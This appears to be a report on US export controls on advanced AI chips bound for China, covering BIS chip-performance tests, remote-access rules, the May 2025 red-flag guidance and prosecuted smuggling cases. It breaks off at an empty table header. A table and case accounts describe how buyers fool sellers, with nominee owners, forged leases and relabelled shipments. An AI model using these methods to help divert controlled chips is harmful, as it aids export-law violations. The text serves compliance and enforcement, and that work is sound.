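# Preventing the diversion of advanced AI chips to China: compliance guidance, data-centre access and the limits of enforcement

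## Which chips are controlled and how they can reach Chinese users

The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the restrictions in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times since. Chinese users have continued to obtain the computing power in two ways. Smugglers bring chips into China through third countries, which breaks US law. Chinese companies also rent chips that stay in data centres abroad, known as remote access, which was generally lawful until November 2026.

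### Why Washington restricted the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. In the accompanying press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials said China used advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and logistics, and to commit human rights abuses. Thea Rozman Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, added that China wanted to lead the world in artificial intelligence by 2030 and was using its computing capacity to track its citizens.

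The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cites China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian research and industry also serve the armed forces. If Washington is right about that strategy, banning sales only to the Chinese army would achieve little, because the army could use chips that civilian companies had bought. The controls therefore cover civilian buyers too. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems.

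Industry objected to the 2022 rule from the start, and BIS received 43 relevant comments on it. One commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, so cautious companies would give up lawful sales. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about the United States acting alone and meant to keep the controls narrow. But it rejected a long notice period because six months' warning would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

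### How the rules changed, 2022 to 2025

The 2022 limits were based on how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling the A800 and H800 in China, versions of its best chips with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and set simpler limits based on computing power, which covered both models.

From 17 November 2023, the same rule required sellers to obtain a licence for several dozen more countries that the US government associates with security or missile risks, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. BIS would presume approval for most buyers in those countries, but denial for China. Sellers also needed a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain) was headquartered in China, wherever the buyer took delivery.

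Nvidia then designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, to stay below the new limits. According to the research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s by April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for that chip too. Washington lifted the requirement in July 2025, and China then restricted H20 imports itself.

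In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and controlled the weights of some AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but two days before that, BIS announced that it would not enforce it, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier recounts in *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025). The controls went back to where they had stood in December 2024. On the day of the announcement, BIS also issued guidance on red flags, the signs in a transaction that should make a seller inquire before going ahead.

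The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took another eighteen months to repeal the Diffusion Rule formally, and the delay left companies unsure which duties had survived. Some wondered whether the 2023 ultimate-parent requirement still applied to them. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. By then BIS had also relaxed one part of the policy. Since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it has reviewed applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and weaker chips case by case.

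### How BIS measures a chip

BIS measures computing power by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second at its peak. Each step counts as two operations, which accounts for the 2 in the formula. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers that go into the calculation. Chip makers usually publish operations per second with the doubling already included, so in practice one multiplies the advertised speed, in trillions, by the bit length.

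Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers in its fastest version. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, at roughly 990 trillion operations per second, so multiplying by 16 gives the same TPP. Multiplying by the bit length lets BIS compare chips advertised at different precisions. Nvidia also quotes double the speed for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but BIS does not count that gain.

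The main limit in BIS classification 3A090.a is a TPP of 4,800. The H100 exceeds it more than threefold. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under half the limit. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres is 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from a larger number of small, efficient chips. Related classifications cover servers that contain controlled chips, and "advanced AI chip" here includes those servers.

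The total processing performance (TPP) of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs. US regulations, as reproduced on the customs site CustomsMobile, require licence applicants to state this sum, called the aggregate TPP. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 127,000. Researchers estimating China's computing power prefer a more intuitive unit, the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s that would supply the same power. Epoch AI bases the conversion on 8-bit speed. On that basis, an H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, and China's H20 imports up to April 2025 come to around 220,000 H100-equivalents.

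### The legal vocabulary

The controls form part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The EAR cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines separately. An export is a shipment out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, even if the server does not move. Goods that pass through one country on their way to another count as exports to the final destination. A seller in California who ships servers to Kuala Lumpur for onward delivery to Shenzhen has therefore exported them to China, whatever address is on the first waybill.

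Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. They can still fall under US export controls through the foreign direct product rule. This rule applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to a foreign-made advanced chip if it was produced directly from certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made from such technology. Leading chip factories depend on American design software and machinery, so moving an Nvidia chip from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport under US law.

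A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an export, reexport or transfer. Whether a seller needs one depends first on the destination. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* places China in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, alongside Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea. For export purposes China includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules add it by name. Malaysia and Singapore are in none of the groups that mattered for chips before November 2026, and until then an ordinary buyer could take delivery in either country without a US licence.

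An export may need a licence because of who the buyer is, even if the destination alone would not require one. One test is where the buyer's ultimate parent is based. Between November 2023 and November 2026, exports to a Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company needed a licence, while exports to a Malaysian company with no such parent generally did not, even if all its customers were Chinese. Since then, exports to a buyer in Malaysia have generally needed a licence unless its ultimate parent is American. The other test is the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence that BIS often refuses. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who goes on it. A listed company can get around the list by trading through an affiliate with a different name. BIS wrote a rule in September 2025 to cover affiliates, but suspended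 it six weeks later until 9 November 2026, absent an extension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

Many of these duties also depend on what the seller knew. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "knowledge" to include certainty and "an awareness of a high probability", and it infers such awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. Suppose a distributor receives an order for two hundred servers from a company founded last month, and the delivery address is a flat. The distributor cannot protect itself by declining to ask where the servers are going. It is harder to say how much a seller has to find out, because each company in the supply chain has only part of the information.

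### From the chip designer to the user

For example, a server with eight H100s might be bound for a data centre in Malaysia in 2024. Nvidia designs the chips, has a manufacturer in Taiwan produce them, and sells them to a server maker such as Dell, Asus or Super Micro. Nvidia knows how many chips each server maker is buying. For a large project, it often also knows the intended customer, and it can send staff to inspect the site. Epoch AI cites a press account of a broker whose $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. An inspection establishes where the servers are that day, but someone can still move them the following week.

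The server maker builds the chips into a finished machine with a serial number. It holds the purchase order, the delivery address and any end-user statement it requested. It can check those details against a real building with a power supply when it sells directly to a data centre, but when it sells to a distributor, it may know only the name the distributor gave for the final customer.

Distributors buy servers and resell them, sometimes to other distributors. A distributor negotiates with the buyer, sees which bank account the money comes from and can visit the premises, so it is often better placed than anyone further up the supply chain to notice that a customer has no data centre. But it earns its money by completing the sale. If it lies about the customer, or believes a customer who lies, the server maker and Nvidia both work from false information.

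Freight companies carry the server and see addresses, weights and declared contents. Under the EAR, a forwarding agent arranges the export from the United States, and an intermediate consignee helps deliver the goods to the final recipient. Neither is the end-user, defined as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. A front company that takes delivery in Malaysia only to send the crates onward is an intermediary under this definition, even if it is listed as the end-user in its paperwork.

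In the lawful case, the server reaches a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power (called an Infrastructure as a Service provider in US documents). The provider knows more than anyone else about the machine, including where it is, whether it is running, which account is using it and who pays the bill. It may know less about the company behind the account, particularly if the customer signed up through a subsidiary or a reseller, and it does not ordinarily inspect what customers compute. The customer need not appear in the export records, because for the original shipment the cloud provider is both the buyer and the user. A company in Hangzhou could run training jobs on the server every night, and neither Nvidia nor the server maker would learn of it from the sale.

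### Smuggling and remote access

Diversion means sending a controlled item to a user or place other than the one declared or licensed. The form that most concerns Washington is smuggling chips into China. Diversion often involves transshipment, the movement of goods through an intermediate country, although most transshipment is ordinary trade. Epoch AI divides chip smuggling into two stages. Smugglers first take the chips out of the legitimate supply chain, typically by having a pass-through company order them, and then sell them to a user in China. Some Chinese users arrange both stages themselves through a shell company.

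The first stage breaks US law. If the seller knew the servers were going to China, the shipment was an unlicensed export. If a buyer in Malaysia deceived the seller and sent the servers on to China, the buyer made an unlicensed reexport. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Relatively few of the known cases have ended in a conviction, though, and Epoch AI notes that most of the evidence is allegations from indictments and journalists that no court has yet tested.

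The second stage is selling the restricted chips inside China, which is not illegal there. Under US rules the same sale is an unlicensed in-country transfer, but American prosecutors have little power over a dealer who never leaves Shenzhen. Dealers there also need to find customers, so reporters can locate them more easily than the people who moved the chips across the border.

The EAR govern "items", meaning goods, software and technology, and remote use of somebody else's computer is none of these. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS took the same view in 2014. Neither opinion dealt with AI, but both were still BIS's position when it introduced the chip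 controls in 2022.

The rules therefore treated owning chips very differently from renting them. From November 2023, a Chinese company needed a licence to install a thousand H100s in its own Malaysian data centre, and BIS would presumably refuse it. The same company could rent the same number of H100s from a Malaysian cloud provider without a licence.

Chinese companies were generally permitted to rent advanced chips until November 2026, but cloud providers and their suppliers still had to comply with sanctions lists and restrictions on particular end uses. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that training AI models for Chinese companies could require a licence if the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the BIS rule that ended the general permission, requires a licence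 to supply chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with a Chinese ultimate parent. The rule also sets out BIS's positions on the legality of earlier rentals. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls these positions "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so whether some deployments from before November 2026 were legal remains open to dispute.

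The routes also differ in how much control remains after the sale. Neither the maker nor the US government can reliably recover a server once it is in China, whereas a cloud provider can close a customer's account the same day. But a single company can use both routes, and outsiders may struggle to tell which one it is using. A cloud provider that bought servers for Malaysia in 2024 and rented them to a Chinese client was generally within the rules. If it shipped some of those servers on to China, it was smuggling. The purchase orders would look the same in either case, so someone would have to count the machines at the data centre to tell the difference.

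## The May 2025 US guidance for chip sellers and cloud providers

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies that sell advanced AI chips how to recognise a buyer who might divert them. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven red flags and seven steps for investigating a customer. BIS published it alongside a policy statement on training AI models for Chinese companies and a warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips.

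BIS had abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule the same day, so a seller could still ship to an ordinary buyer in Malaysia without a licence, and any check before delivery was up to the seller. The law firm Arnold & Porter described the new approach in *Rescind and Replace* (2025) as using the threat of enforcement to obtain "more stringent voluntary due diligence".

### The eleven red flags

Two of the flags concern the buyer's history. BIS wants sellers to look closely at customers that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began, and at customers that had received some but have bought far more since. A company that appeared or grew quickly after that date may be buying for Chinese users who can no longer buy directly. But the market for AI chips grew enormously over the same period, so by 2025 the only large buyers that raised neither flag were long-standing customers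 whose purchases had stayed fairly flat.

Most of the other flags help a seller judge whether the buyer is a working business at a real location. A customer may order more chips than one person could use but give only a home address, or its address may turn out to belong to a law firm, a virtual office or a shipping company. The paperwork may name a recipient with no obvious use for large numbers of chips, such as a bank, a mail centre or a freight forwarder. BIS also tells sellers to be wary if they do not know where the servers will end up, or if the purchaser's address is in a country for which the chips already need a licence.

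Sellers should also compare the customer's address with those on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with other US lists of restricted parties. This can reveal a new company that shares an office with a listed one. Another red flag is a customer that has almost no online presence, or whose English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.

The ownership flag applies when the seller cannot determine whether the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another D:5 country or Macau, or when the customer refuses to say. Because of the ultimate-parent rule, a seller who cannot identify the parent does not know whether the sale needs a licence.

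Another red flag is a data centre operator that cannot confirm it has the electricity, cooling and floor space to run the servers. A buyer who plans to send the servers on to China doesn't need these at the declared address and may not have arranged them.

The last flag applies to cloud providers that cannot or will not affirm that their users are not headquartered in China. The Singapore branch of a Beijing company counts as Chinese, because the test is where the company is headquartered. In May 2025, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad lawfully, but a cloud provider that truthfully said it had such customers still raised a red flag, and its supplier then had to find out more about them.

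### The seven due-diligence actions

BIS recommended seven actions for dealing with new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside Country Group A:1. That group consists mostly of US allies and does not include Malaysia or Singapore.

A seller can begin most of the checks with desk research. It should find out when the customer was founded, trace its ownership to the ultimate parent, and judge whether its line of business fits the order. Before they do business, the seller should also warn the customer that US export rules cover the chips and that sending them to China and certain other countries requires a licence. The warning would make it harder for a buyer to claim it didn't know the rules.

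The fifth action is to obtain an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will receive the chips and what they will do with them. The customer should promise not to pass the chips on for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS suggested that the certificate contain:

- the customer's name, address, website, line of business and role in the sale, with a copy of the business licence if the customer is new;
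- whether the customer will use the chips, hold them in stock, resell them or rent out access to them, and, for a resale, the next buyer's name and address;
- the end user, if that is someone else, and the addresses for delivery and installation;
- the location of the headquarters or ultimate parent of both the customer and the end user;
- the items in the order, with their export classifications;
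- a promise to comply with the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and to impose the same duties on later buyers;
- the name, title, telephone number, email address and signature of the person certifying all this, with the date.

The seller should then read the certificate for errors and omissions. BIS gave the example of a telephone number from a different country than the one where the customer is supposed to be. If a customer is unwilling to sign part of the certificate, that may also be a red flag.

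For the sixth action, the seller asks the data centre for a written attestation that the end user has permission to operate there and that the site can run the type of server in the order. This brings in a second company, which may have no stake in the sale. BIS called it best practice for suppliers to visit the site as well, or to have independent certified auditors confirm the attestation.

The seventh action is to determine whether the data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced AI chips. BIS reasoned that sites of this size could give Chinese companies access to enough chips to train AI models for military intelligence or weapons programmes. As worded, the threshold depends on the site's capacity, so an order for fifty servers deserves extra scrutiny if they are going to a 30-megawatt hall. BIS did not specify what this scrutiny should involve.

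### How voluntary guidance creates legal risk

The guidance adds no licence requirement. Skipping all seven actions would not in itself be a violation if the buyer turned out to be honest. The legal risk comes from Supplement No. 3 to Part 732, older guidance that BIS has printed alongside the regulations, on how companies should behave when their duties depend on what they know.

Under the older guidance, a seller who sees no red flags may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it. Once a seller receives information containing a red flag, it has to inquire. One of BIS's examples is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. The seller should then reconsider everything it has learned, and can go ahead with the sale if there is a good explanation. If doubts remain, it should either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application.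 If a seller ships despite an unexplained red flag, BIS may treat it as having had "knowledge" of a violation.

The eleven new red flags that BIS published in May 2025 increased the number of sales in which a seller has to ask questions. One of them is missing power capacity, so a distributor now has a much weaker argument that a customer's electricity supply is none of its business.

A company also cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding information about where its products are going. BIS says that sellers must not tell their sales staff to keep customers from discussing the real destination, and it usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. BIS can attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole company. If a salesman hears that the servers are going to Shenzhen, his employer may be liable even if he never tells the compliance department.

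The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), wrote that the new documents "confer 'knowledge' on the exporter community". This slightly overstates the effect of the red flags, because a general warning that some new companies are fronts does not prove that a seller knew a particular customer was one. BIS would still need evidence about that sale, such as an employee's email noting that the delivery address was a law office.

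Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025), another law firm, expected BIS to build cases on the part of the definition of knowledge that covers "awareness of a high probability". It warned that companies would then have to make and defend "inherently subjective judgments" about how much to investigate. WilmerHale also reported that a senior BIS official had promised heavier penalties where red flags were present or the exporter had checked too little. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily found similar expectations at other firms (*BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way, Law Firms Say*). Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have an interest in stressing the danger, but the duty to inquire into red flags is much older than the 2025 guidance.

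### Training AI models for Chinese companies

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) deals with chips that stay in a data centre abroad while a Chinese company uses them. BIS described the statement as an update to its earlier advisory opinions, but it did not start treating every rental as an export. It identified three related activities that could need a licence:

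- supplying chips to a cloud provider, if the supplier knows that the provider will use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau;
- changing the end use or end user of chips that a provider already has, so that they serve to train such models;
- supporting such training as a "US person", a term that includes American citizens and companies.

The second activity is an in-country transfer, so a cloud provider could need a licence for servers it already owns. For the third, Arnold & Porter noted that the restriction on US persons also applies to work involving items outside the EAR.

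For all three activities, a licence is needed only if the party also has "knowledge" that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Because training means feeding a model large quantities of data to improve its performance, the statement does not cover renting chips to run a finished model.

Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* breaks the test into two steps. A supplier first asks whether the chips will train a model for a company from China or another D:5 country. If so, that is a red flag, and the supplier then asks whether it has knowledge of a prohibited use. The firm adds that ignoring the red flag could be enough for BIS to bring an enforcement action. BIS may well proceed that way, but under the policy statement itself, a Chinese customer alone is not enough to require a licence.

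For example, a data centre in Johor might rent a thousand chips to a Chinese online retailer that is training a customer-service model. The policy statement requires no licence for this, because nothing points to a weapons or intelligence use. If the customer were a research institute that the data centre knew to be building a model for Chinese military intelligence, both conditions would be met. A harder case is a Chinese AI company that trains a general-purpose model and publishes it for anyone to download, including the army. The policy statement leaves unclear how likely military use must be before the supplier "knows" of it.

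BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies, including cloud providers, on the Entity List for training models that could support weapons programmes or military intelligence, even if this trigger was not met and they had broken no rule. A listed provider would have trouble buying more American chips.

BIS also invited cloud providers to promise more than the law required. In its suggested certificate, the provider attests that it is not giving any company headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau access to advanced AI chips for training models, even harmless ones. The data centre serving the online retailer could therefore comply fully with the policy statement and still be unable to sign the certificate.

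### An invented order

Suppose that in June 2025 a Malaysian company founded in 2024 asks a distributor for 500 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100s. The company and its order are invented. It wants 4,000 chips in all. Assuming that each server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, the servers need:

500 × 10 kW = 5,000 kW = 5 MW

If cooling and electrical losses add 30 per cent, the data centre has to supply about 6.5 megawatts for this customer alone. At an assumed $250,000 each, the servers cost $125 million, about the size of the broker's order that reportedly triggered an inspection by Nvidia staff.

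The order alone falls short of BIS's 10-megawatt threshold, which on the same assumption corresponds to 1,000 servers before cooling. But the site may have room for many more servers, and the extra scrutiny would then still apply.

The founding date raises the first red flag, because a company that did not exist before October 2022 cannot have received chips before that date. Any other red flags depend on the details. Suppose the company describes itself as a cloud provider and plans to rent space in another company's data centre in Johor. Its registered address is a virtual office in Kuala Lumpur, and its website is a single page. A Singapore holding company owns all its shares, but the buyer has not said who owns the holding company. The buyer describes its future customers only as "businesses across Asia".

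These details raise four more flags: the virtual office, the thin website, the unidentified parent and the missing assurance about Chinese users. There would be a sixth if the data centre did not confirm that it has the power and cooling. The distributor should also search the screening list for other companies at the Kuala Lumpur address. Malaysia raises no flag, because in June 2025 it was not among the countries for which chips needed a licence.

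The distributor now has to ask questions, and a dishonest buyer could falsify some answers more easily than others:

| Question | How a buyer could deceive the seller | What the seller could check |
|---|---|---|
| How old is the business? | Buy a dormant company with an earlier founding date | Company register, past accounts, references from suppliers |
| Who is the ultimate parent? | Use nominee shareholders or a false ownership chart | Registers in Malaysia and Singapore, though these may show only the nominee |
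| Where will the servers run? | Forge a lease or a letter from the data centre | Contact the operator through details found independently, then visit |
| Can the site supply 6.5 MW? | Overstate its spare capacity | Inspect the grid connection, cooling and empty racks with an engineer |
| Who will use the chips? | Invent customers or hide a Chinese parent | Ask for signed contracts and call the customers |
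| Will the servers stay there? | Promise that they will | Nothing at the time of sale; serial numbers on a later visit |

The power supply is probably the hardest thing to fake. A forger can produce a convincing lease in an afternoon, but 500 servers need a large grid connection, and an engineer would notice if the building lacked one. A smuggler might still rent genuine data-centre space for a few months and move the servers out after the inspectors leave.

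Honest answers could clear up every flag. The founders may have run data centres for a Malaysian telephone company, and their bank may confirm a loan secured on the servers. If the Singapore company belongs to two Malaysian families and the first customers are local banks, the distributor can record the explanations and ship. If the owner is a company in Hangzhou, the distributor needs a licence even if the rest of the paperwork is good. If the buyer refuses to identify the owner, the distributor should decline the order or take it to BIS.

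The same order would be handled differently today. Under the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires chip exporters to carry out due diligence on their customers, and a buyer in Malaysia without an American parent generally needs a licence.

### What each company can find out

BIS addressed the guidance to the whole industry and did not divide the compliance work among companies in the supply chain, although each can answer different questions.

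A chip designer such as Nvidia supplies all the competing server makers. It could require them to report the customer and installation site for every large order, and compare the reports. If our invented company ordered 100 servers from each of five suppliers, each supplier would see only an order needing 1 megawatt. Only the designer could add up the orders and check whether the site in Johor had 5 megawatts available.

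A server maker's contact with customers after a sale can reveal signs of diversion. BIS has long treated a customer's refusal of routine installation, training or maintenance as a red flag, since someone planning to move a machine may not want the manufacturer's engineers to visit. If a user in Shenzhen requests repairs to a server sold to Malaysia, the maker has to resolve whether a required licence is missing before doing the work, or risk acting with knowledge of a violation.

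The distributor deals with the buyer directly, so it can ask for the business licence. If the buyer is another dealer, the distributor should get the name of the next customer. It cannot treat "for resale" as a complete answer, because BIS lists uncertainty about the ultimate owner or user as itself a red flag, particularly for advanced computing items, where a seller would normally know who that is.

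A cloud provider can ask each customer where its ultimate parent is headquartered, check the answer against billing records and watch for accounts that suddenly start using thousands of chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, the law firm Gibson Dunn said BIS was raising its expectations of both cloud providers and the companies that supply them. Hughes Hubbard & Reed told foreign data centres to expect more questions from chip suppliers worried about missing a "high probability" of a violation. A supplier may refuse to sell to a provider that will not answer, even if the provider has done nothing illegal.

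### What the checks miss

Most of the seven actions depend on statements by the buyer or someone the buyer has chosen. A smuggler willing to break US export law will hardly hesitate to sign a false certificate. The data-centre attestation is more useful because it comes from another company, but the operator may be part of the scheme or honestly confirm a lease that the buyer never intends to use. US prosecutors allege that buyers got past checks of this kind in the Super Micro server case.

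The first red flag also applies to every legitimate new company. Many cloud companies started after 2022 because demand for AI computing took off then, so they have no purchase history from before the controls. A seller can investigate each one properly, which is expensive, or refuse small unknown firms and sell only to large established ones. If it instead approves new companies without investigating them because nearly all of them raise the flag, the flag is useless. BIS lets sellers proceed once they have a satisfactory explanation, but it did not say how much evidence a two-year-old company must provide.

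Resale is a more basic problem. The certificate commits the customer to pass the US rules on to later buyers, but the original seller has no contract with those buyers and may never learn their names. The guidance offers little help once the chips have shipped. BIS recommended site visits as best practice, but it set no schedule for repeating them and did not ask sellers to track the chips.

Even so, a false certificate can be useful to investigators. BIS prohibits misrepresentation and concealment of material facts in all export control documents, so a lie in one can itself be a violation. The certificate also shows who made the promise and when. A buyer caught sending servers to China cannot claim that nobody mentioned a licence if it signed a warning about the licence rules and named a false end user. The seller's records can also count against the seller, for instance if its staff discussed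 the virtual office and then shipped the servers without asking about it.

A signed certificate deters only people whom the authorities can reach and who stand to lose more than they gain. The director who signs for a shell company may own nothing and live outside the United States, and the chips may be in China by the time anyone checks the certificate against the facts. The paperwork can also protect a careless seller. BIS lets sellers rely on their customers' statements when there are no red flags, so a seller who supplies a smuggler with an older company, a proper office and a plausible website can use the smuggler's statements as an excuse.

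## Shell companies, small shipments and the resale market in China

A seller has little reason to think about export law when an American company says it is buying chips for use in America. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, owned Hao Global, a company that had been dormant since 2014. Between October 2024 and May 2025 he used it to buy Nvidia chips for customers in China. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The US attorney in Houston called it the first conviction in an AI chip diversion case.

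In charging documents, prosecutors have alleged similar schemes at Janford Realtor in Florida and ALX Solutions in California.

### Hao Global

Hsu agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160.8 million, or just under $22,900 a chip, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors usually put the scheme at about $160 million, including attempted exports. Investigators say that about $50 million worth of chips reached China and that they stopped roughly $100 million more.

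The Wire China pieced together the individual deals from court papers. In October 2024 Hsu bought 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips, from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York, then flew them to Hong Kong via Singapore. As far as Lenovo could tell from the paperwork, it had made a domestic sale, which needed no export licence.

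The second customer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. It wired Hsu $1.5 million in January 2025, and two days later he paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards with 2,400 chips. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. When Hsu tried to export the first batch through Atlanta in February, BIS agents detained it. The paperwork misdescribed the goods, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

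Hsu then began sending chips to warehouses around New York City. Much of what happened there is disputed. Prosecutors have charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a small technology company in Brooklyn, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company. Both pleaded not guilty.

*Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), written by a BIS agent, alleges that Gong hired workers to cover Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. Export filings then described the goods as adapters bound for an air-freight facility near Toronto airport and stated that no licence was required. The classification field was blank. The listed exporter was a Colorado company, but agents who visited its address found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it.

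These filings began in March 2025, a few weeks after the Atlanta detention, and continued for two months. On 10 May agents received information about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent visited two days later and watched two workers changing labels. One told him the relabelling was for "export purposes". BIS removed the goods on 13 May, the same day it published its list of red flags.

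The people waiting for the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them. *Criminal Complaint*, by another BIS agent, Fox (2025), describes the negotiations that followed. One of the people expecting the chips offered $1 million for the goods' return but wanted them inspected first. Yuan allegedly arranged six inspectors and agreed to tell them not to mention China. The inspectors checked the boxes on 27 May, and the money arrived in a bank account that the US government had set up. Three lorries came for the chips the next morning, and BIS agents detained the goods again, this time openly. The goods included 91 baseboards with eight H200s each, or 728 chips. BIS valued all the detained boards and servers at about $30.3 million.

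The network had sources besides Hsu. Shipping papers in the New Jersey warehouse named a Massachusetts retailer as the seller of some of the goods, and an invoice listed an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s. If the government's account is right, the Hong Kong customer could have kept obtaining chips without Hao Global. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that whoever reported the shipment had done so "out of the goodness of their heart". He favours a bill in Congress that would give whistleblowers stronger incentives.

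### Janford Realtor and ALX Solutions

Prosecutors allege that four people, including the two owners of Janford Realtor in Tampa, used the company as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal. The indictment, summarised in the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), covers four attempted exports. The first two sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

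The A100, an older Nvidia chip, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a little under a third of the H100's speed. The 400 A100s that allegedly got through are therefore equivalent to about 126 H100s. Prosecutors say the group received more than $3.89 million from China and hid the chips' destination with false paperwork and fake contracts.

One of the four defendants ran the Alabama electronics company that allegedly supplied chips to the others. Corvex, an AI computing company that had been about to hire him, told Fortune (2025) that it had no part in the alleged activities and had withdrawn its job offer. All four were arrested in November 2025, and Fortune (2026) still described the claims against them as allegations the following May. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how investigators first learned of the scheme.

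ALX Solutions was founded in El Monte, California, in 2022, shortly after the chip controls began. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* alleges that ALX sent at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, which never paid for the goods. The money allegedly came from businesses in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

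Prosecutors put the value of the exports at tens of millions of dollars but did not say how many chips were involved. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the goods included H100s. Investigators compared ALX's export records with its business records, then searched its office and seized two phones. They say the phones contained messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade US law. The two defendants did not enter pleas at their first court appearance in August 2025.

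In October 2026, prosecutors accused Earthmade Computer, a California reseller, of shipping servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China. They valued the scheme at $300 million (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*).

### Who could have noticed

Nearly all of these sales took place before BIS published its eleven red flags. But sellers already had a duty to inquire about suspicious facts, and several of the red flags would have been visible at the time.

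| Case | Warning sign | Who could have seen it |
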